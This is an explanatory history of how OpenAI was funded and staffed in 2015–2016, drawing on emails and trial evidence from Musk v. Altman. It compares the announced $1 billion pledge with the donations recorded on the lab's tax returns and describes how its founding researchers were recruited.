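# How OpenAI's early backers funded the lab and recruited its founding researchers

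## The market for machine-learning researchers in 2015 and the plan for a nonprofit lab

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a small technical team, two co-chairs and an announced $1 billion in funding commitments. Google and Facebook were already paying very large sums for researchers in the field. Four founders did most of the planning. Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that gives start-ups a small investment and extensive advice in return for a share in them. Elon Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had invested in DeepMind, a London AI company he came to see as OpenAI's chief rival. Greg Brockman, an engineer who had left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe earlier that year, drafted the new lab's announcement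 and sent out its offer letters. Ilya Sutskever, a research scientist at Google, was the only one of the four with a reputation in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples.

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in August 2024, and a jury heard the case in April and May 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the planning in 2015 comes from emails that surfaced in that lawsuit or that OpenAI posted on its website in response to Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them, and *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's running list for The Verge, describes the trial exhibits one by one. The emails were written at the time, so they are better evidence than memories offered a decade later. However, lawyers chose many of them to help win the case, and the founders settled a good deal by phone.

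### Deep learning and the price of its specialists

Deep learning is a way of training a program instead of writing out its rules. The program is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. At first the weights are random and the output is useless. During training, software feeds the network an example, such as a photograph of a dog, and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. After many such corrections, the network can label photographs it was not trained on. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* notes that such networks rest on general mathematical principles and do not closely mimic real neurons,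 and dates the first deep-learning products, for understanding speech, to 2012. That year, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network.

The basic method was old and public, but few people could make it work. Few university groups had kept working on neural networks while the approach was out of fashion, and much of the craft (how to set the starting weights, how big a correction to make, what to do when training stalls) passed from supervisor to student. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) cited an estimate by Yoshua Bengio, who led one such group in Montreal, that only about 50 deep-learning experts existed worldwide, many of them still graduate students. His estimate was a guess, and the article doesn't define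 an expert, but companies behaved as though something like it were true. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, thought that his company already employed between 5 and 50 percent of the leading experts in machine learning as a whole. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, compared leading experts' seven-figure pay with that of some first-year quarterbacks in American football.

Sutskever put the belief behind this market plainly in an email to Musk of February 2016. "Powerful ideas are produced by top people," he wrote, while massive computer clusters helped but mattered less. If he was right, a newcomer could do without Google's data centres so long as it had a few of Google's people. A charity might just manage that. (By the summer of 2017 Sutskever was pressing for far more hardware, and the case for a charity looked weaker.)

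Two purchases give an idea of what such people cost. The first was in March 2013, when Google bought DNNresearch, a company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had incorporated the year before. The University of Toronto announced that Google had acquired it "for its research on deep neural networks". Google did not disclose the price, according to *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), a news report from the week of the sale. Later accounts, including 21CTO's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, put it at $44 million, or nearly $15 million for each of the three, after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind bid against Google. The sum is plausible, but an account written more than ten years after the sale is weak evidence for it.

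Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It again confirmed the purchase without disclosing the price, so outsiders can safely give only a range. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) cites a report by the news site Re/code that put the price at $400 million and described the deal as largely an acquisition of talent. MIT Technology Review reported "more than $400 million". Two years later, an article from *The Economist*, reprinted by Machine Learning Times, mentioned a rumour of around $600 million, and the highest reports reach $650 million.

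Bengio estimated that about a dozen of DeepMind's 50 employees were deep-learning experts, roughly a quarter of the world's supply by his count. The lowest price works out to about $33 million per expert, or $8 million per employee. These figures aren't wages, and Google also acquired software that had learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image and beat an expert human at three of them. But DeepMind had never released a product, and Bengio thought its concentration of experts was the main reason for the sale.

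Google offered researchers more than money. Norvig recalled that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. But Bengio stayed at his university because he could choose his own problems there, and he doubted that ten times the salary would make him happier. A lab that could not match Google's offers would need to find more researchers like him.

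### The plan in the emails

Altman wrote to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. He thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He wondered whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that it could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that some sort of nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

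A nonprofit cannot offer its researchers equity, which is how people at start-ups get rich. In a fuller outline sent to Musk on 24 June, Altman proposed that the lab pay researchers a competitive salary and that they also receive equity in YC. Their fortunes would then depend on YC's start-ups rather than on what they built, which he thought "should eliminate some of the conflict".

The June outline also proposed that the lab try to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed future that seemed to Altman the safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five governors would decide what that meant when it was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar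 of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The person running the team should probably not be a governor. The outline left open what to publish as open source. Altman also asked Musk to visit about once a month, or at least to support the lab publicly, because either would help with recruiting. Musk's full reply was "Agree on all".

So the first design relied heavily on the judgment of five rich men, only two of whom took posts when the lab opened. It had no rule about what the governors could release. Altman proposed one in October, in an exchange that Field summarises. He and Musk would be the first two members of a "Safety Board", with room for three more over the following year. He called the board the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, implying that nobody could release it alone. In the same message he suggested a starting commitment of $100 million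 from Musk and asked about a further $30 million over five years. He hoped to secure Gates the next week and expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had an AI lab at Facebook. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in "what turns out to be the wrong direction". Tech Emails, an archive of court documents, also reproduces this line.

By 20 November the draft no longer included the Safety Board. Altman now planned a Delaware nonprofit with the working name YC AI and an ordinary board of directors made up of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would later elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require this board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This looks weaker than the October arrangement, because the directors who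 steered the lab would also have judged its releases.

Musk did not comment on the safety clause. He objected that the lab should be independent of YC, though with YC's support, and that a nonprofit salary together with YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He added that it would probably be better "to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary American company with shareholders. Within days, after a call with Brockman, he instead suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning solely a charity, which would try to earn more than it spent but keep any surplus in reserve.

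The sequence matters because each side in the later lawsuit could use part of it to support its case. In a December post, OpenAI (2024) published the C corp message as proof that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. PBS reported that the company's lawyer also pressed him on his 2015 emails about structure when he testified in April 2026. Musk's suit relied on the charitable purpose. Together, the November emails suggest that he had no settled view of the legal form that month, though he asked both times for independence from YC.

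The founders incorporated OpenAI as a nonprofit on 8 December 2015. According to a 2026 federal court order (FindLaw, *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*), its specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, the lab would "seek to open source" it for that purpose, and no private person was to gain. Field quotes different wording from the incorporation papers, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2024) stated its mission that way in a March 2024 post, so the court's text is the safer guide to what the founders signed in 2015. The court's account of the founding quotes no clause that gives the board a veto over dangerous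 releases.

### What it means to give money to a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no owners. It may take in more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for its purpose rather than pay it out as dividends. The relevant kind here is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which is exempt from income tax. Its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in December 2015, but a pledge is a stated intention to give and doesn't show how much they gave. The usual way to check is to read Form 990, the return that a tax-exempt organisation files each year with the Internal Revenue Service. The form is public and shows the organisation's income, spending and highest salaries.

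Two kinds of intermediary complicate the check. A new organisation often has to wait for its exemption, and in the meantime a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity, can receive gifts and pass them on. OpenAI's sponsor was YC.org, a charitable arm of Y Combinator. Musk's first donations went through it, so part of the early money can appear in YC.org's books before it appears in OpenAI's. After the exemption came through, Musk gave through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity, in his case at Vanguard and at Fidelity. The donor gives up ownership of the money paid in and can then only recommend where it should go. According to the order on FindLaw, Musk had notice that the funds would own the money and that he would no longer control it. In practice this made little difference to where the money went, since neither side could point to an occasion when YC.org or a fund had failed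 to pass on a gift as he directed.

### Why they wanted a lab at all

One motive was fear that Google, which by then owned DeepMind, would get to AGI first and alone. The evidence that Altman had this fear is his email of 25 May. For Musk, it is the November exchange in Field's list, where he proposed calling the lab "Freemind" as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and a February 2016 email in which he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Fortune (2023) also wrote that the two men launched OpenAI to counter Google's dominance. The court ascribed the conclusion to the founders in general, but the phrase it quotes, "someone other than Google", is Altman's. The clearest statement from Brockman and Sutskever came in September 2017, when they told Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create an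 "AGI dictatorship".

The other motive was to spread the benefits of AI. It appears in Altman's June outline and in a note to an aide in April 2016, in which Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Altman testified in May 2026 that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). By then he was a defendant with an interest in showing that Musk had wanted too much control, so the older emails deserve more weight.

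The public announcement deserves less weight. It promised to spread AI as widely as possible, but three days before it appeared, Musk told Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent". In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as that point approached. He thought sharing everything was the right policy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

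## The $1 billion pledge and the money that arrived

OpenAI's launch announcement cited $1 billion in pledges, but Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, according to a March 2024 OpenAI statement summarised in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). That smaller figure was still under discussion on the evening of 22 November 2015, when Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch post.

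Musk replied about an hour and a half later that $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment instead. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message.

Musk chose the $1 billion figure for how it would sound and did not mention a budget. The offer letters that Brockman attached to the same email listed a salary of $175,000, so ten employees would have cost less than $2 million a year before computers and rent.

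On 11 December OpenAI (2015) named nine donors. Altman, Brockman and Musk were founders of the lab. The other individuals were Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn; Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator; and Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. The organisations were Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power; Infosys, an Indian technology-services company; and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm. "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion," the founders wrote, although they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

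OpenAI gave no breakdown, and there is none in the archive's emails from the nineteen days between Musk's reply and the launch. Because Musk had promised to make up any shortfall, the sentence could have been true even if the other eight had promised very little, though nobody outside the group could have known that.

Some reporters then made the claim stronger. Fortune (2015) wrote on launch day of "the $1 billion donated", and two days later SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) reported that the lab was starting out with $1 billion in donations.

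A decade later, the parties still disagreed about who had made the pledge. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk himself had "pledged $1 billion in donations". That October, in a motion asking the judge to decide several of Musk's claims without a trial, OpenAI (2025) again attributed the commitment to its donors as a group. As the trial opened, Fortune (2026) quoted the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, as saying that Musk "had committed a billion dollars to OpenAI, and then he reneged".

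Musk conceded part of this on the witness stand. He testified that he had said he would commit "up to" a billion dollars, according to The Verge's trial update *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*. That version best fits the November email, in which he offered a guarantee whose size depended on what the others gave. OpenAI and Khosla both had an interest in making his broken promise look as large as possible.

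### The total in the tax returns

OpenAI's Forms 990 give a reliable total. The news organisation ProPublica republishes their figures in *Openai Inc*, which lists the following for the first five years.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
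| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |

The contributions add up to $133.2 million, and the nonprofit took in another $3,066 in 2021. So about 13 percent of the announced billion had arrived six years after the launch. Expenses fell sharply in 2019 because most of the work moved to OpenAI LP, the for-profit subsidiary the lab announced that March, so the later figures are a poor guide to OpenAI's total spending.

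The other published totals agree with this one. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI put contributions between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million. In March 2024 it had said, as Metz and Ghaffary reported, that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk put his own contribution at $38 million under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes his qualification that he was speaking "in strict monetary terms". Subtracting $38 million from $133.2 million leaves about $95 million from other donors, which is consistent with the 2024 statement. Musk therefore supplied a little under 30 percent of the donations, and a little under 4 percent of the $1 billion pledged.

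He also told the court that he had contributed his reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. That may be partly true, particularly for recruitment, but his reputation should not be counted as funding.

An American charity that uses standard accrual accounting records a firm, unconditional promise as an asset when the donor makes it, even if the cash will come years later. OpenAI's balance sheet showed total assets of $2.7 million at the end of 2016. If it used accrual accounting, its accountants did not treat the $1 billion pledge as money firmly owed to the lab.

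Musk wanted the lab to look serious beside the large companies, and he was right that $100 million would look small. DeepMind's expenses in 2017 are usually given as $442 million, roughly fifteen times OpenAI's $28.7 million, about half of which was pay. At DeepMind's 2017 rate, everything that donors gave OpenAI through 2021 would have lasted less than four months, and the full billion would have lasted a little over two years.

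### Who gave it

Much less is documented about individual donors. A public charity can omit donors' names from the published copy of its Form 990, and OpenAI's lawyers redacted the breakdown in the October 2025 motion. The available information comes from testimony, a few sums that reporters found in court filings, and the lab's own announcements.

Altman testified about fundraising in 2018, and The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* names the major donors. Two of the original nine are among them. Hoffman gave through his Aphorism Foundation. AWS is also listed, but without an amount or any indication of whether it gave cash or computing time. Under the Form 990 instructions, charities do not count donated services as contributions, so if AWS gave free computing, some of its support may not be included in the $133.2 million.

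There is no documented payment from Thiel, Infosys, Livingston or Brockman. Any of them could have given privately or through a donor-advised fund, but without a record they can't be cited as having helped to pay for the lab. TechStory reports that, according to the tax filings, YC Research never donated. The money that YC.org passed on to OpenAI included Musk's gifts, so it does not count as Y Combinator's own.

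Several of the largest donors were not on the 2015 list. In February 2018, OpenAI welcomed as donors Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur; Gabe Newell, head of the video-game company Valve; Michael Seibel of Y Combinator; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; and the Olympic athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton (OpenAI, 2018). The lab also announced that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution" and that Musk, who was leaving the board, would continue to donate.

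Newell is the only one of these new donors whose exact contribution is known. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* cites a court submission of undisputed facts that lists a gift of $20,008,279 from him in 2018. Excluding Musk's donations, it was the second largest on the list. PC Gamer does not name the largest, but it was most likely the $30 million grant, spread over three years, from the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

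The Verge's list of major donors also includes Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Fidelity Charitable. The Fidelity Charitable entry could refer to Musk's donor-advised fund there or to somebody else's.

Altman's contribution is the hardest to determine. He reportedly lent OpenAI $10 million, but a loan has to be repaid, so it should not count towards the pledge. The returns on ProPublica's page show that the nonprofit's total liabilities were about $93,000 at the end of 2016, $3.4 million at the end of 2017, $23.8 million at the end of 2018 and $268,000 at the end of 2019. Of those four dates, the end of 2018 is the only one when OpenAI could have owed Altman $10 million. On its 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI answered "No" to a question that covers debts to founders, directors and substantial contributors. If Altman did lend the nonprofit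 $10 million, then by the end of 2019 OpenAI had repaid him, he had forgiven the debt, or the new company had taken it on.

| Donor | Stated commitment | Payment on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named in December 2015** | | | |
| Elon Musk | Whatever the others did not provide, up to $1 billion | $38 million | Bloomberg Government |
| Sam Altman | No individual sum | No documented gift; a reported loan of $10 million | ProPublica, for total liabilities only |
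| Greg Brockman | No individual sum | None documented | OpenAI, for the pledge only |
| Reid Hoffman | No individual sum; an increase announced in 2018 | Gave through the Aphorism Foundation; amount not public | *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* |
| Jessica Livingston | No individual sum | None documented | OpenAI, for the pledge only |
| Peter Thiel | No individual sum | None documented | OpenAI, for the pledge only |
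| Amazon Web Services | No individual sum | A major donor; amount and form not public | *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* |
| Infosys | No individual sum | None documented | OpenAI, for the pledge only |
| YC Research | No individual sum | No gift of its own | TechStory |
| **Joined later** | | | |
| Good Ventures (Moskovitz) | $30 million over three years | A major donor; yearly amounts not public in the trial coverage | *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* |
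| Gabe Newell | No sum announced | $20,008,279 | PC Gamer |
| Alameda Research | No sum announced | A major donor; amount not public | *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* |
| McCaleb, Seibel, Tallinn, the Eatons | No sums announced | Amounts not public | OpenAI |

Newell's gift and the $30 million grant both came later, from donors who had no part in the 2015 pledge. Together they total $50 million, more than half of what OpenAI received from donors other than Musk. OpenAI raised a sum equal to 13 percent of the pledge in all. If it received the grant in full, the nine original donors gave at most about $83 million of that, or about 8 percent of the pledge.

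### Cheap computing from Microsoft, and a machine from Nvidia

Some companies offered OpenAI computing on special terms. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk a non-binding term sheet from Microsoft. Over three years, OpenAI would use computing with a list price of $60 million on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for $10 million. If it used less than $10 million worth, it would still owe the difference.

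Microsoft wanted publicity in return. OpenAI would evaluate CNTK, Microsoft's software for building neural networks, and two Azure services for handling large jobs and large amounts of data. It would then "evangelize" these products to other researchers and developers, and promote Azure as its preferred public cloud. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would jointly announce the partnership at a Microsoft conference. Microsoft was trying to catch up with Amazon in cloud computing, so the endorsement of a well-known AI lab was presumably very valuable to it.

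Musk replied within the hour that the terms "made me feel nauseous", and pasted in the paragraph about evangelizing. He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time and to let people know about it, but he wanted no contract, so that either side could stop at any time. Altman answered that he had had the same reaction and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the section. He explained that the founders had originally asked only for spare capacity, but the research team wanted a contract to be more certain that the machines would be available. Musk's arrangement would have protected the lab's independence but made long experiments harder to plan.

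Four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported new terms. Microsoft would do the agreement "for a full $50m", OpenAI would owe only a good-faith effort at its own discretion, and either side could end the deal at any time. Musk accepted on the condition that Microsoft not use the deal in "active messaging". He added that not looking like a marketing tool for Microsoft would be worth far more than $50 million.

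It isn't clear what the $50 million was. It equals the discount in the first offer ($60 million less $10 million), so Teller may have meant that Microsoft would give the whole discount without the marketing conditions. He may also have meant $50 million of computing, but he did not say what OpenAI would pay for it. Either way, it was a supplier's concession and should not be counted as a donation. List prices also overstate the value of such a deal, because large customers seldom pay them. Even so, the amount was large for a lab whose donors gave $47 million in cash and other contributions in 2016 and 2017 combined.

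Musk had also helped with hardware that spring. In an April 2016 email exchange described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, he asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, the DGX-1. The machine, which Nvidia had just announced at $129,000, was a single box with eight graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. Huang promised OpenAI one of the first, and a photograph among the exhibits appears to show him delivering it while Musk stands nearby. The Verge describes it as a gift from Huang rather than a purchase. Its price was small compared with the Microsoft discount, but Musk helped the lab get the machine early, which a new nonprofit might have struggled to do by itself.

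### A signal to recruits, or a misleading headline

The founders meant the launch to attract researchers, and a researcher with a secure job at Google had good reason to ask whether a new nonprofit would still be paying salaries in three years. A large commitment offers that reassurance even if most of the money stays with the donors. The founders also said, in the same sentence as the $1 billion figure, that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, and they were roughly right. OpenAI spent about $40 million in its first two full years and $91 million in its first three, or 4 and 9 percent of the pledge. Nine percent is perhaps more than "tiny", but anyone who read the whole sentence in 2015 would have had a fair idea of how slowly the money would be spent.

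Musk seems to have been sincere about the pledge. He wrote "This is real" in a private email, where he had no public to impress, and later gave more than any other donor whose total is known.

The word "committed" implied that if OpenAI spent slowly, it could draw on the rest of the pledge later, and in 2018 it needed that money. Altman testified that the lab set out to raise $100 million that year and raised just under $50 million, which matches the tax return. He described running the organisation "on a shoestring" with an "extremely short runway of cash". As a defendant, he had a reason to stress the harm done by Musk, who had suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, but the balance sheet supports his account. At the end of 2018, OpenAI had assets of $25.9 million and liabilities of $23.8 million. The difference would have covered about two weeks of spending at that year's rate.

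This was the situation Musk had promised to cover. By his own account, he stopped giving because he had lost faith in the lab's mission, as a donor is usually free to do. But the $1 billion had always depended on his willingness to keep giving, although the announcement attributed it to nine donors. Musk described OpenAI more accurately when he wrote to Huang in April 2016, calling it a non-profit "funded by me and a few others".

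So the figure honestly reflected what Musk intended, but it was a poor guide to how much money the lab could rely on. The launch post would have been fairer if it had stated that one donor had agreed to underwrite the total. Researchers who were then deciding whether to leave well-funded employers had the most reason to care, but the post included only the sum and the list of names.

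## Hiring the founding team in late 2015

### The dinner in Menlo Park

Brockman did most of the recruiting work, although he was new to the field. When he was thinking of leaving Stripe in 2015, its co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to talk to Altman. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Collison had hoped Altman would persuade him to stay. Instead, Altman told Brockman within minutes that he was clearly ready to leave (five minutes in Brockman's early account, three in the 2026 interview). The two then discovered that they were both thinking about doing something in AI.

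Brockman describes the following weeks in *My path to OpenAI*, a post he wrote about a year after leaving Stripe, and so closer to the events than anything he said in court. He taught himself deep learning. He asked two friends in the field, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, what to read, worked through an introductory book and entered contests on Kaggle, where programmers compete to make the best predictions from a data set. In June Altman told him that the YC lab was going ahead and that its purpose was "to build safe human-level AI". Brockman thought very few people would have had the audacity to put it that way, and decided he had found his next business partner.

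Altman arranged the dinner about a month later, which would put it in July. In a later post, Brockman dated it to August 2015. He recalled that Amodei, Olah, Sutskever, Musk, Altman, Brockman's college friend Paul Christiano, and a few others were "on the list". The list doesn't prove who attended, but there is good evidence that Brockman, Altman, Musk and Sutskever did. Brockman remembered meeting Musk and Sutskever there for the first time, and Altman drove him back to San Francisco afterwards. *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) also places Musk and Sutskever at the dinner. Brockman testified that Musk arrived an hour late, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Amodei, Olah and Christiano probably came too.

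The guests discussed how far off human-level AI was and what kind of organisation could best make it beneficial. By Brockman's account, they agreed that it had to be a nonprofit, so that no other incentive would dilute its mission, and that it had to work at the forefront of the field, which meant hiring the best researchers. Altman had already suggested a nonprofit to Musk in May, so the dinner confirmed that part of the plan. The guests also considered whether anyone could assemble such a lab from nothing, and concluded that it was "not obviously impossible".

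On the drive home, Brockman volunteered to work on the lab full time. Of the guests he names, only Musk, Altman and Sutskever joined him as founders that year. Amodei, Olah and Christiano joined OpenAI later.

### Bengio's advice and a day in Napa

Brockman had helped Stripe grow from 4 people to 250 and knew how to hire engineers, but after a few months of reading he still could not rank scientists. He went to see Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal professor who had estimated that the world had about 50 deep-learning experts, and used his advice to draw up a list of the best researchers in the field. Cade Metz told this story in Wired in April 2016, and his article is the fullest early account of the hiring. Bengio was a sensible person to ask because he knew the small academic groups from which the companies were recruiting.

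Even with a good list of candidates, someone had to join first. A researcher with a secure job, or several offers of one, had little reason to join an empty lab, even if it might become attractive once others had arrived. Brockman called this the "symmetry problem", according to Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, a machine-made summary of a podcast interview he gave in 2026. Suppose that ten candidates would each join if at least four of the others did. With the same salary and mission, they might all join or all stay put, depending on which they expected the others to do, and either expectation would prove correct. An organiser can therefore do a lot by letting them meet.

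Brockman invited ten researchers to a winery in the Napa Valley, north of San Francisco. No formal offers had gone out yet, according to the podcast summary. Brockman testified that before the launch, the group sat in traffic for an hour and a half without noticing because they were having such a good time. This was most likely on the same outing. Lopatto was not charmed by the story, but it suggests the trip was meant to let the group enjoy spending time together.

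According to the notes to the same interview in Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the day also produced a three-step research plan that OpenAI has followed for a decade. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman remembered writing the plan down in November 2015. If both recollections are right, the trip took place that month or shortly before. That timing fits Metz's report that Brockman gave the ten researchers three weeks to decide. It also fits the offer letters, which Brockman was sending out by 22 November, less than three weeks before the launch.

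The plan probably also helped with recruiting. Candidates who had spent a day arguing about what to work on had some reason to think of the lab as theirs. That could have mattered more than any of the terms they were offered to researchers who, like Bengio, cared most about choosing their own problems.

Nine of the ten recruits in Napa accepted. That number is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, which names nine technical founders but includes Brockman, who can't have recruited himself. Brockman may have counted himself, or the ten in Napa may have been a slightly different group from the founders. Three of the other eight founders, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata, were better known as engineers or entrepreneurs than as machine-learning researchers. The acceptance rate covers only people who were already interested enough to spend a day in Napa with the organisers,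 so it doesn't show how often leading researchers in general said yes.

### The first offers

YC Research sent the first offer letters, with a salary of $175,000, because OpenAI did not yet exist as a legal entity. A separate letter added 0.25 percent of each Y Combinator batch, the group of start-ups the firm funded together, for as long as the employee was there. This was formally payment for advising YC, but in practice it was the replacement for equity that Altman had suggested in June.

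In a February 2016 email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman called the stock "hard to value exactly" but estimated its worth. He assumed that staff would wait eight years before they could sell, and took off 20 percent of the value for each year of waiting. On that basis, 0.12 percent of YC's stock, received in a year, was worth $125,000 at the time and would be worth about $750,000 after eight years. The original 0.25 percent would then have been worth about $260,000 a year, which brings the first offer to roughly $435,000, with 40 percent of it in cash.

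The rest of the letter was fairly ordinary for a Californian start-up. It offered health insurance, paid parental leave, help with visas, and unlimited holiday with a recommendation to take four weeks. The lab would pay for a conference if the employee was presenting work there or had been asked to attend. Employment was at will, so either side could end it at any time. Brockman apologised in his covering message for any "bumpiness", since these were the first official offers the group had made.

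Musk said the template "seems fine" but wanted the default to be a cash bonus that staff would earn by staying and could convert into YC stock or possibly SpaceX stock. The lab used a version of this idea in its 2016 pay scheme, after the founding team had signed.

### A launch post written for recruits

Brockman sent Musk the offer terms and an early draft of the launch post in the same email. Above all, Brockman wanted the post to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely. Musk wanted to aim the post more at the general public. He suggested ending the public version with a link to a longer, more technical one for recruiting.

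By 8 December Musk had changed his mind. He told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and that he was "not sure Greg totally gets that". The criticism was harsh, since Brockman had argued for something very similar sixteen days earlier.

Musk sent three opening paragraphs, and Altman returned his own version about an hour later. Altman cut Musk's elaborate language about a future "desired by the sum of humanity" and wrote more plainly that AI should not be concentrated in the hands of a few. In the last paragraph, which Altman left unchanged, Musk warned that the outcome was uncertain and "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but added that the goal and the structure were right, and hoped that this mattered most to "the best in the field". This paragraph was meant for perhaps a few hundred people who had other offers, not the general public.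 Mentioning the low pay was a clever way to recruit them, because such a warning puts off the candidates who care most about pay.

In the version that OpenAI published three days later, the warning was replaced with "the work is difficult". None of the released emails explains the change. Altman was arranging a pay rise on the morning of the launch, which may have made the warning awkward to keep, or one of the founders may have noticed that rival employers could use it to argue against joining OpenAI. The new wording is less informative because it could describe any demanding job.

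The body of the post was also useful for hiring. In it, OpenAI promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The post also named the founding team and five advisers, with links for many of them. Uncertainty about who else would join had held up the first group, but researchers deciding whether to apply could now check the list.

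### 11 December 2015

OpenAI launched on a Friday, in the week when much of the field was in Montreal for NIPS, then the main annual conference on neural networks. At 11.30 that morning Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind had been "literally cornering people at NIPS". He asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He believed the mission motivated them all, but thought a raise would be a good signal that the lab would take care of them.

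Musk replied by asking whether Sutskever, who had wavered over leaving Google, was a solid yes, and offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain. At 12.15 Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word. Twenty minutes later he reported that everyone felt great and that the news would go out at 1.30.

The raise came the day after the launch. Brockman later told Musk that the lab had increased everyone's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and told the team that it was financially committed to them as it became successful. In return it asked each of them for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". They were employed at will and could still leave, so the promise depended on their honour. It was probably still worth asking for, because people find it harder to negotiate with a rival just after accepting a 57 percent raise they hadn't requested. If all nine technical founders received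 the raise, it cost $900,000 a year, which was modest for a lab with a claimed $1 billion behind it.

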